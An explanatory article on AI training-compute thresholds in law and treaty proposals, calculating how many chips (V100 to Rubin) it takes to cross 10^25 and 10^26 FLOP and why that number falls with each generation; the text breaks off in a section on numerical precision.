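# How many chips it takes to cross an AI training-compute threshold, and why the number keeps falling

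## What is a training-compute threshold, and what has it to do with counting chips?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or proposed treaty. If training an AI model takes more operations than that, a rule applies to the model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California's law on frontier AI has one of 10^26. Both laws impose reporting and risk-management duties above their thresholds. Several proposed treaties would ban training above a threshold.

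Each new generation of AI chips performs more operations per second, so a developer with newer chips needs fewer of them to reach the same total in the same time. Although this matters little to a regulator who receives honest reports from companies, it matters a great deal to an inspector who suspects a government of training a model in secret, because the number of chips determines how large a facility the inspector is looking for.

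### Operations, speed and chips

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A training run's compute is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

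*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and so can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, one A100 would take about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and about 53,000 of them would take a week. Real training runs achieve only part of a chip's top speed, so they need more chips or more time.

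The A100 is an AI chip, or accelerator, a processor specialised for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. During a training run, large numbers of these chips process data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pre-training, the biggest stage, usually comes first. Developers then refine the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

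Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number in a calculation, commonly 16, 8 or 4. A chip can perform more operations per second with fewer bits, so it matters whether a low-precision operation counts as a full one.

### The thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that class. Providers in the class must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August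 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

That omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the 10^25 threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend the number and lists more efficient hardware as one possible reason.

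California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has the higher threshold. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law also covers developers who have begun a training run that they intend to take past 10^26. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether the definition needs updating, considering among other things whether outsiders can verify that a model meets it.

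The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the models' parameters from theft, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Between those dates, California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which combined 10^26 with a cost threshold of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. Chinese legal scholars also included training compute among the criteria for stricter oversight in a 2024 draft law.

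AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states that have enacted frontier-AI laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers, again with a revenue threshold of $500 million, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. Illinois's law takes effect at the same time. Tam's *United States*, a survey of American frontier-AI rules, reports that bills in Congress for mandatory audits and pre-deployment evaluations had not become law by the autumn of 2026. As of December 2026, the EU's 10^25 threshold and California's 10^26 threshold therefore both remain in force.

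Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, developers would cover the factor of ten between the two laws' thresholds in only about a year and a half. Neither law limits how large a model anyone may train.

### The thresholds in treaty proposals

Some treaty proposals would forbid crossing a training-compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and finds that four specify thresholds. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a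 Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training needs permission or monitoring above | Limit on hardware or its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
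| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, prohibition above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, prohibition above 10^20 |

The prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs as large as some that developers have already carried out. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They argue that nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous abilities, and that a threshold set too high could do immense harm. Miotti and Aguirre would ban only much larger runs, but they would require licences from 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as in the EU. A developer who now has to notify the Commission would therefore need permission under either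 plan.

### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators care about what a model can do. They cannot test a model before it exists, but they can ask how much computation its developer has planned. Because large runs are expensive and companies plan such spending carefully, Erben and colleagues infer that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that the model will pass the threshold. The expense also keeps universities and small companies out of scope.

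Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or code. A developer can also estimate the total in two ways, from the hardware and from the design of the model. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and investigate any large difference. For the hardware estimate, developers would report the number and type of chips, the length of the run and the expected utilisation (the share of their top speed that the chips actually achieve). Part of the evidence is therefore a count of chips, even where a law sets its threshold only in FLOP.

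Heim and Koessler argue that cheating by using less compute is mostly self-defeating, because a smaller run with the same methods yields a weaker model. The evidence for this link is good when models are measured by how well they predict the next piece of text. Erben and colleagues reproduce data from the research group Epoch AI on 231 language models, and those from larger training runs tended to predict better. The correlation is weaker for scores averaged over many tasks, and compute is not a reliable guide to performance on any single task.

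Training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to a model's ability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and some models gain ability by doing more computation after training, when they answer a question. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinement after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning usually takes only around 1% of the computation of pre-training.

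Because of this last point, people disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, because the known relationships between compute and performance apply to pre-training, and because many different firms repeatedly fine-tune the same model. Both the EU and California count the later stages as well. A year after his paper with Koessler, Heim co-wrote the study for the Commission, which favours counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model. It cites DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used roughly 20% of their compute after pre-training. When the later stages take that large a share, the broader count looks like the better rule.

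Sara Hooker raised a more basic objection in 2024, that compute is a poor stand-in for risk and any fixed number will soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, and that the results of that study should decide what the developer has to do. This is a persuasive defence of the EU and California laws, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. It is a much weaker defence of a treaty that bans training at the threshold, because no closer study follows and a mistake in either direction stands until the parties change the number.

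### Two kinds of threshold

Except for the last column of the table, everything so far concerns training thresholds, which are compute totals for a model or a training run. A registration threshold is an amount of hardware. Anyone who holds more chips than that in one group must declare them and accept monitoring, whatever the chips are doing. Alongside its 10^26 training threshold, Biden's order contained a rule of this type, which required owners of computing clusters above a certain speed to report them. Heim and Koessler point out that such a rule applies to anyone who merely possesses computing infrastructure, which can run finished models as well as train new ones.

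Scher and colleagues set their registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, so different types of chips can be added together. An H100 performs at most roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about three times as many as an A100. Miotti's licence for 10^17 FLOP/s therefore begins at about 100 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre's for 10^18 FLOP/s begins at about 1,000.

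Training time links the two kinds of threshold. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the total at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. Someone could therefore break the ban with a group of chips small enough to escape registration, if they ran it for long enough.

### Why a treaty verifier looks for chips

A company under the EU or California rules reports its own training compute, and the regulator can compare that total with bills, cloud records and the model's design. Governments that distrust one another want assurance about runs that nobody has reported, so they have no total to check. Nor can any instrument outside the building measure the total, which is the sum of months of past computation inside it.

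Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Only a few companies can make them, so inspectors can track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten's general principle is that wherever there is enough hardware to violate an agreement, it must be under control. Verifiers then have to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that have been hidden.

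The treaty sets its threshold as a number of operations, but people searching for hidden chips need to know how many chips could perform that many operations before anyone noticed. The number of chips depends on their speed and the time available, and it falls whenever a manufacturer releases a faster chip, even if the treaty stays the same.

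## How is the number of chips worked out?

To find how many chips a training run needs, divide the threshold by the number of operations that one chip can perform in the time available. A chip at its top speed would perform P operations every second. In practice it achieves only a fraction U of that speed, its utilisation, so in T seconds it performs P × U × T operations. If C is the threshold, the number of chips N is:

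N = C / (P × U × T)

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use a hardware estimate, which is the same formula rearranged to solve for C. The arithmetic is simple, and most mistakes come from the inputs.

The law or treaty sets C. If the law or treaty counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, as the EU and California do, T has to include the time spent on all three.

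### Peak speed

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. According to a footnote, this is the speed "with sparsity", and the speed without it is half as high. Sparsity here means setting half of the model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. Developers who report their utilisation normally measure it against the lower figure, 989 trillion. Putting the higher figure into the formula therefore gives half the number of chips that the run needs.

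The number 1,979 is also the H100's correct speed in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, according to Nvidia's instructions for benchmarking the chip. A reader who sees the number without a label cannot tell whether it is a usable 8-bit speed or a 16-bit speed inflated by sparsity.

The datasheet lists two versions of the H100. The slower one plugs into a standard server slot and has a usable 16-bit speed of about 757 trillion FLOP/s, so a developer would need about 30% more of them than of the faster one. Scher and colleagues define their H100-equivalent by the faster version. The calculations below also use that version, with its speed rounded to 990 trillion FLOP/s.

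### Utilisation

Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. Chips lose time waiting for data from their own memory and for earlier calculations to finish. In a large cluster they also wait for one another, because each chip handles only part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others over a network.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes these losses in unusual detail. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s. The network connected chips at full speed within groups of 3,072, but had much less capacity between groups. The engineers therefore arranged the work so that the chips exchanging the most data were in the same server. Utilisation was between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage of training.

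Other developers have done better. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites 55.2% for a ByteDance system with 12,288 chips. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 56% of the peak, in a project that used 128 H100s. It also cites an estimate that an H100 can reach at most 794.5 trillion FLOP/s when it multiplies matrices, which is the main work of training. That is about 80% of the official peak, so no training run will come close to 100%.

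Breakdowns also waste time, because the chips work in step and a single faulty one can stop the whole job. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for recovering from interruptions, cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, and 2.7 hours for Llama's job on about 16,000. The Llama Team recorded 466 interruptions during one 54-day period, of which 47 were planned. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant work from engineers. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. ByteDance later reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

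A training run can take much longer than its measured utilisation implies. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, mentions a run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilisation but took about 57.

A utilisation figure that covers only the hours when training is running omits this lost time, so if T is calendar time, U has to be lower. Llama's 41% utilisation during 90% of the time comes to about 37% overall. Erben and colleagues cite a smaller estimate, that the failures reduced Llama's utilisation by about 1%. Either correction is small compared with the difference between a well-run cluster and a badly run one.

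### A worked case: the H100 for 90 days

Erben and colleagues report that the largest training runs usually last two to four months, and they cite a view that no run is likely to exceed a year. Ninety days is therefore typical for a developer training openly, though someone training in secret might accept a longer run. The calculation for the H100 at 16 bits, with 40% utilisation, is as follows.

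1. Each chip performs 990 × 10^12 × 0.40 = 396 × 10^12 operations per second.
2. Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds, so each chip performs about 3.08 × 10^21 operations in total.
3. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore takes 10^25 / (3.08 × 10^21), or about 3,250 chips.

California's threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high and takes about 32,500 chips. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training at 10^24, which takes about 325. xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. That is about three times as many as a developer would need to cross California's threshold in 90 days.

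The formula divides by both U and T, so halving either doubles the number of chips. The table shows the rounded number of H100s needed to reach 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits.

| Utilisation | 45 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13,000 | 6,500 | 3,250 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 6,500 | 3,250 | 1,620 | 800 |
| 60% | 4,330 | 2,170 | 1,080 | 530 |

The number of chips multiplied by the number of days stays the same along each row. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 292,000 chip-days, whether a developer uses many chips for a short time or a few for a long time. An inspector who wants to know the smallest number of chips that could cross a threshold should assume high utilisation and a long period. A cautious-looking assumption such as 20% utilisation could make a hidden cluster seem larger and easier to find than it is.

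### Testing the formula on Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published the model's size and hardware details. Its total training compute can be estimated without counting chips. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the Llama Team's reported total. A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues, which allows for the longer texts in the training data, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

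With 16,384 chips, the team measured about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which it reports as 41% utilisation. At that speed the cluster performs about 6.55 × 10^18 FLOP/s and needs about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If it does useful work only 90% of the time, it needs about 75 days.

The Llama Team's record of interruptions covers 54 days, which the team calls a "snapshot period". The cluster could have completed at most about 80% of the training in that time, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* mistakenly treats the 54 days as the length of the training run. Putting 54 days into the formula gives about 20,400 chips, roughly a quarter more than Meta used.

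Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, a summary published with the model, gives a better check. It lists 30.84 million chip-hours for training the 405B model, or about 78 days on 16,384 chips. If the chips did useful work 90% of the time, the formula predicts about 29.3 million chip-hours, which is within about 5% of the recorded figure. That is as close as could be expected, because the two estimates of the model's total compute differ by more than 5%.

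The estimate's accuracy depends on knowing the utilisation, which Meta measured and published. An outsider who knew only that utilisation was probably between 20% and 60% would have estimated between about 9,900 and 29,600 chips for a 75-day run. This wider range is more realistic for an undeclared cluster.

### Where chips and time stop trading evenly

The formula implies that twice as many chips will finish in half the time. This is roughly true over a wide range, but not for very small or very large numbers of chips.

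Very large clusters are less efficient. When the Llama Team went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, the speed of each chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, so doubling the number of chips made training only about 1.86 times as fast. The team had kept the amount of data per step constant, which left each group of chips with less work between exchanges. Hardware also fails more often as a cluster grows, and Erben and colleagues expect a failure about every 30 minutes at 100,000 chips. In theory, a developer could reach 10^26 FLOP in 30 days with about 97,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, but would probably need more in practice. ByteDance achieved 55.2% utilisation on 12,288 chips, which suggests that good engineering can offset much of the loss, at least at that size.

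A small group of chips may not have enough memory to hold the model. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill more than ten chips. Training also has to store the planned change to each parameter, records of earlier changes and many intermediate results. Nvidia's training recipe for benchmarking this model needs at least 576 chips with 80 gigabytes each, though a developer who accepted slower training could probably use fewer.

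Memory is a weak safeguard against hidden training, however, because it restricts which models a small cluster can train much more than it restricts the total number of operations the cluster can perform. Even 576 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than five years to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that went into Llama 3.1 405B, so a secret developer would run out of time well before running out of memory. The developer could also train a smaller model on more text. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations, and its parameters would fit on a single H100, although training it would take several. The model might perform somewhat worse than a larger one trained with the same compute, but the Llama Team found that, at large compute budgets, small changes in the balance between model size and data made little difference to performance.

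### Checking a published figure: 16 chips for 730 days

Scher and colleagues chose their registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents partly because so few chips would take a long time to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the time at 730 days and argues that a run that long would be unprecedented and might be detected. It does not state the precision or utilisation assumed in this calculation.

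Sixteen H100s running at their full 16-bit speed for 730 days would perform 16 × 989 × 10^12 × 730 × 86,400 operations, which is almost exactly 10^24. So at 16 bits, the figure holds only if the chips run at 100% of their peak for two years. They would need about 910 days even at the highest speed that *Deep Ignorance* cites for matrix multiplication, about three and a half years at the 56% of peak that the paper reports achieving, and about five years at 40%.

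The notes to the full draft agreement explain the difference. Scher and colleagues assumed 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which they describe as "realistic but optimistic". The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so half of its 8-bit peak equals its full 16-bit peak. Their arithmetic is correct, but the two-year figure depends on training at 8 bits, which the shorter explanation doesn't mention.

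Two years is the safer figure for planning a verification regime, because it assumes a more capable violator. Both figures assume that the violator uses no more than 16 chips. Finishing within 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation would take about 325 H100s, or twenty times the registration threshold.

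## How far has the number fallen with each generation of chips?

The table below uses the same assumptions as the H100 example (16-bit precision, 40% utilisation and 90 days) and changes only the chip. All five chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of AI chip that NVIDIA makes. The speeds listed are peak speeds without sparsity.

| Chip | Year | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP |
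|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 25,700 | 257,000 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 10,300 | 103,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,430 | 14,300 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 804 | 8,040 |

The figure for Rubin comes from a preliminary datasheet that NVIDIA published in June 2026. Epoch AI lists the speeds of the four older chips, rounded to two digits, in its table of hardware performance.

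The number fell by a factor of 32 in nine years, halving about every 1.8 years. It fell in steps as each new generation arrived, and the biggest step came just before the table begins. NVIDIA's P100, released in 2016, had a 16-bit speed of about 19 trillion FLOP/s, so a developer would have needed roughly 170,000 of them to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days. The V100, released a year later, cut the number to 25,700.

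NVIDIA sells Rubin GPUs in racks of 72. In 90 days, 12 racks could cross the EU's threshold and 112 could cross California's. A single rack would take about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, the total at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

These numbers apply to developers who can buy NVIDIA's newest chips, which Chinese developers often cannot do because of American export controls. At the end of 2025 the United States agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved customers abroad. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same 16-bit speed, so a developer would also need 3,250 H200s. Epoch AI lists Huawei's Ascend 920 at about 900 trillion FLOP/s and the older Ascend 910B at 380 trillion, so a developer would need about 3,570 of the first or 8,500 of the second. A government restricted to these chips would need four to ten times as many as one with access to Rubin.

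### How fast the number falls

If chip speed grows by a fraction g each year, the number of chips needed falls from N to N / (1 + g)^t after t years. It halves every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is also how long chip speed takes to double. If speed grows 36% a year, the number of chips falls by about 26% a year, since 1/1.36 is about 0.74.

That 36% is Epoch AI's estimate for 16-bit speed, and it means the number of chips halves every 2.3 years. The database behind it covers more than 180 AI chips from NVIDIA, Google, AMD, Huawei and other manufacturers, and some consumer graphics cards. Its 16-bit figures run from 2016 to 2025. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that 32-bit speed also doubled every 2.3 years, based on 47 chips released since 2010. It had 16-bit matrix speeds for only eight chips, too few to fit a trend.

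Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index, puts the growth of 16-bit speed at 43% a year, which would halve the number of chips every 1.9 years. This is probably not independent evidence. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) uses Epoch's data for its charts of training compute and training time, and the 43% may well be an earlier reading of the same hardware database.

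The fastest estimate comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT. They collected the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to the peak speeds. On that curve, speed at 16 bits grew 62.3% a year, which halves the number of chips needed every 1.43 years. When they used only the best GPU of each year, speed grew 68.7% a year.

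The last column of the next table applies each rate to the H100's 3,250 chips for four years, roughly the time between the H100 and Rubin.

| Estimate | Sample | Growth in 16-bit speed per year | Halving time of the chip count | Predicted chips for 10^25 after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI chips from many makers, 2016–2025 | 36% | 2.3 years | 950 |
| Stanford HAI | Probably an earlier edition of Epoch's data | 43% | 1.9 years | 780 |
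| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all GPUs | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.4 years | 470 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best GPU each year | A subset of the same GPUs | 69% | 1.3 years | 400 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different samples of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Epoch gives too much weight to chips that few people use, while their own sample consists of the chips that most AI developers buy.

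The other reason matters more for forecasts. Since 2017, GPUs have contained specialised units for multiplying matrices as well as ordinary arithmetic units. Epoch analyses the two separately, so its trend excludes the jump in speed from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them because both compete for space on the same chip. For GPUs made before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, they use the 32-bit speed. Their curve therefore includes the gains from 16-bit circuits and then from matrix units, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold.

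That tenfold gain happened once. Spread evenly over the 18 years of their data, it comes to about 14% a year. Compounding that with Epoch's 36% gives about 55%, so the gain explains most of the difference between the two estimates. The higher rate is a fair description of the past, but a forecast based on it assumes that NVIDIA will keep finding improvements of that size.

None of the estimates includes Rubin, so it can be used to test them. Crossing the threshold takes 804 Rubin chips, which is close to the number implied by the 43% rate and well above the 470 implied by the 62% rate. One chip is weak evidence, but Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that their rates will continue, because many of the improvements were short-term measures that may soon bring diminishing returns. For 16-bit training, the best-supported assumption is that the number of chips halves about every two years.

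All of this assumes that developers can still use 40% of a chip's peak speed as that peak rises. Memory could prevent this. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which GPUs can move data to and from memory grew by only 22.6% a year, so fast chips increasingly risk waiting for data. Rubin goes against this trend. According to NVIDIA's documents, its memory is roughly six times as fast as the H100's, while its 16-bit speed is only four times as high. Memory is therefore no obvious reason for 16-bit utilisation to fall in this generation.

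### Where the extra speed comes from

Matrix units account for the biggest single jump. An ordinary arithmetic unit in a GPU performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. NVIDIA's matrix unit, the Tensor Core, first appeared in the V100 and performed 64 of each per cycle, enough to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third. According to Epoch AI's table, the V100's ordinary units reach about 31 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, a quarter of the chip's speed with Tensor Cores. Later Tensor Cores handle larger grids, but no later generation could repeat the gain from introducing them.

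Manufacturers also fit more transistors onto each chip, which leaves room for more arithmetic units. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and is made by Taiwan's TSMC with a 3-nanometre process. NVIDIA has also changed how it uses the space. The speed of its best GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI developers mostly do not, peaked with the H100 and has since fallen. Del Sozzo and colleagues presume that NVIDIA used the transistors this freed for lower-precision arithmetic.

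The third source is simply a larger product. A die is a single piece of silicon, and NVIDIA's dies had come close to the largest size that chip-printing equipment can make. Since Blackwell, NVIDIA has joined two dies in one package and sold the package as one GPU. The number of dies has therefore fallen much less than the number of GPUs:

| Chip | GPUs for 10^25 FLOP | Dies for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
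| H100 | 3,250 | 3,250 |
| B200 | 1,430 | 2,860 |
| Rubin | 804 | 1,608 |

Between the H100 and the B200, the number of GPUs needed fell by 56%, but the number of dies fell by only 12%. Rubin's dies are much faster than Blackwell's, yet the number of dies needed has only halved in about four years, while the number of GPUs has halved twice.

NVIDIA has counted GPUs both by die and by package. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) reported that NVIDIA had announced a Rubin system called NVL144. The system now on sale is called NVL72, and its 72 GPUs contain 144 dies. A treaty that limited the number of "GPUs" without defining the word could allow twice as much hardware as its drafters intended. The more useful count depends on the inspector's job, because someone monitoring a chip factory sees dies, while someone searching a building for hidden hardware would find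 packages, servers and racks.

### Claims that mix precisions

Other figures for GPU progress are much larger, but most of them compare a new chip at low precision with an old chip at high precision. The best known is "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 the company claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that this compares the P100's 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits with Blackwell's 20,000 trillion at 4 bits with sparsity.

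Sparsity doubles the later figure, and the move from 16 bits to 4 roughly quadruples it. Without these two changes, the gain is still about 130-fold, but the chip count halves about every 1.1 years instead of every 0.8. This is still faster than the other estimates because the comparison starts with the last generation before Tensor Cores and so includes the full gain from their introduction. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that the number of bits cannot keep falling, so a trend that depends on reducing it is a poor basis for forecasts.

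The marketing for Rubin has the same problem. NVIDIA projects that Rubin will train a large model with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200, the faster version of Blackwell. (A chart in the datasheet is labelled "1/4 Fewer GPUs", which would mean three quarters as many.) Most of this gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic, in which Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, so a developer training at that precision would need about 62% as many chips, assuming equal utilisation.

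The "one quarter" claim doesn't belong in a calculation that otherwise uses 16-bit speeds, but it does show that NVIDIA is putting effort into faster low-precision arithmetic. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while Rubin is more than four times as fast. For a developer who can train well with fewer bits, the first table understates how far the number has fallen.

### Why the number of H100-equivalents stays the same

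The amount of hardware needed to cross a threshold has not fallen when measured in H100-equivalents. One Rubin GPU is about 4.04 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so 804 of them equal about 3,250 H100s. The 10,300 A100s also equal about 3,250.

This follows from the formula. To perform 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs chips with a combined peak speed of about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed, so the number of H100-equivalents needed depends only on the threshold, the time and the utilisation. A developer with faster chips needs fewer of them to reach the same combined speed.

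A registration threshold in H100-equivalents therefore does not loosen as chips improve. Sixteen H100-equivalents, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would take as long to perform 10^24 operations on Rubin GPUs as on H100s at the same precision and utilisation. But the number of chips someone can own before having to register them falls with each generation. At 16 bits, the limit equals about 51 A100s, 16 H100s, seven B200s or four Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA sells a four-GPU Rubin unit, the NVL4, which would by itself come to just over 16 H100-equivalents.

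A limit set in H100-equivalents still needs to specify the numerical precision. A Rubin GPU counts as four H100s at 16 bits but almost nine at 8 bits, so two governments that agreed on a limit of 16 H100-equivalents could differ by a factor of about two on how many Rubin GPUs it allows.

The hardware needed to provide the same speed is getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so 3,250 of them would cost about $85 million. The GB200 offers about 1.76 times as much speed per dollar, so the same total speed would cost about $48 million. These prices cover only the chips, not the rest of the servers, the network or the building.

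The cost of crossing a threshold falls more slowly than the number of chips needed, because each new chip is more expensive than the last. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices rose by 14.8% a year and 16-bit speed per dollar by 40.8%. At that rate the cost halves about every two years, while the number of chips halves every 1.4 years in the same data. Epoch AI finds faster improvement since 2023, at 49% a year, but nearly all of it came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Blackwell. Epoch's measure multiplies speed by the number of bits and uses each chip's highest result, so it includes some gains available only at 4 bits.

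The share of the world's AI chips that a developer needs is shrinking fastest of all. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the computing power available for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the share of the total provided by 3,250 H100-equivalents fell about 36-fold in three years. A single site can now hold many times the chips a developer would need. In Japan, NVIDIA and Noetra plan a data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, and 3% of them would be enough to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days.

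## Does an operation at lower precision count as much as one at higher precision?

Under the laws now in force, an operation on 4-bit numbers adds as much to a model's training total as an operation on 16-bit numbers. The newest chips perform about four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16, so a developer who trained entirely at 4 bits could in theory cross a threshold with about a quarter of the chips. The actual reduction is smaller because some training steps need more bits and developers use only part of the extra speed.

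### How 16, 8 and 4 bits store a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits set the number's size as a power of two, and the fraction bits give its digits. More exponent bits let a format represent a wider range of numbers, and more fraction bits reduce the gaps between them.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number |
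|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
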